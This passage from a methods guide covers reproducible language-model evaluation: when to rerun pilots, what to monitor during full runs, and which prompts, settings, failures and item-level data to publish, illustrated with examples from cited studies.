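The pilot should run on the same stack as the full evaluation. Running it twice on that stack shows how many answers change even when the setup stays the same. If some models have to run elsewhere, the evaluator can run one model on both stacks to see whether the results differ enough to matter.

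### What calls for a new pilot

- A new model version. Babu and colleagues ran a Mistral model through Ollama, a program for running models locally, and gave its name without a version number. Ollama silently supplied an older version. They noticed because it agreed with the API version on only 85% of items, where two copies of the same version agreed on 92.5%, and they fixed it by specifying the version in full.
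- A new prompt, prefill, chat template or experimental condition. In one condition of the same study, the prompt listed 30 of another model's choices and always put the chosen option first. The models' own rate of choosing the first option rose from 49.5% to 62.7%. Randomising the order within the list brought it back to about 51%.
- A new version of the library that renders the template, tokenises the text or runs the model.
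- A new number format, including compressed versions of a model, or new hardware.
- A new provider or interface, or a different reasoning setting or token limit.

A new model or prompt needs the whole pilot. After a routine library update, the evaluator can first compare one rendered prompt and the probabilities on ten items with the saved ones. If the prompt matches and the probabilities differ only by small rounding differences, the evaluator can skip the rest of the pilot.

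### What to monitor and publish

A combination that passes the pilot can still fail later. In the main run of *The Quine Test*, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit on about 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's calls, leaving no answer. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Over the whole study, 97.9% of calls gave a usable answer, but the rate was below 90% in 25 of 495 runs. Gemma 4 31B had passed the pilot with an ordinary system message, but it had some of the lowest rates when it followed a description it had written of itself, which included an instruction to say that it had no preferences.

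During the full run, the evaluator should track missing values, refusals, and either option mass or valid replies separately for each combination. With a commercial model, repeating about 20 control questions at the start, middle and end of the run can reveal changes made by the provider. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what would stop the run, such as more than 5% of a combination's items falling below the floor.

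A published evaluation should include:

- one complete rendered prompt for each combination, with the scored position and the token numbers of the options
- the exact model version, provider, library versions, hardware, number format, reasoning setting and token limit
- the pass rules, when the evaluator fixed them, and every later change
- the pilot and full-run figures for each combination: median and minimum option mass, share of items below the floor, valid-first-token rate, controls passed, order consistency, and agreement with free answers
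- every combination repaired or dropped, every item excluded and every run left unfinished, with the reason
- the answer to each item in each order, with the probabilities before renormalisation.

Reporting failures saves other people work, though they are easy to leave out. UK AISI has its researchers report both negative and positive results, partly to prevent duplicated effort. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* accounts for every row that its minimums removed and lists three runs that stopped because the disk was full.

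Item-level data let readers apply a different floor or a stricter parser. Babu and colleagues' parser took the first A or B in a reply, so it would record "I cannot select A or B" as a choice of A. When they rescored their main self-description conditions under two stricter rules, no average result changed by more than 0.003. Saved answers are also more dependable than a rerun, because near ties can come out differently on another machine, although *Inspect India Evals* states that anyone who uses the same model settings will get the same results.
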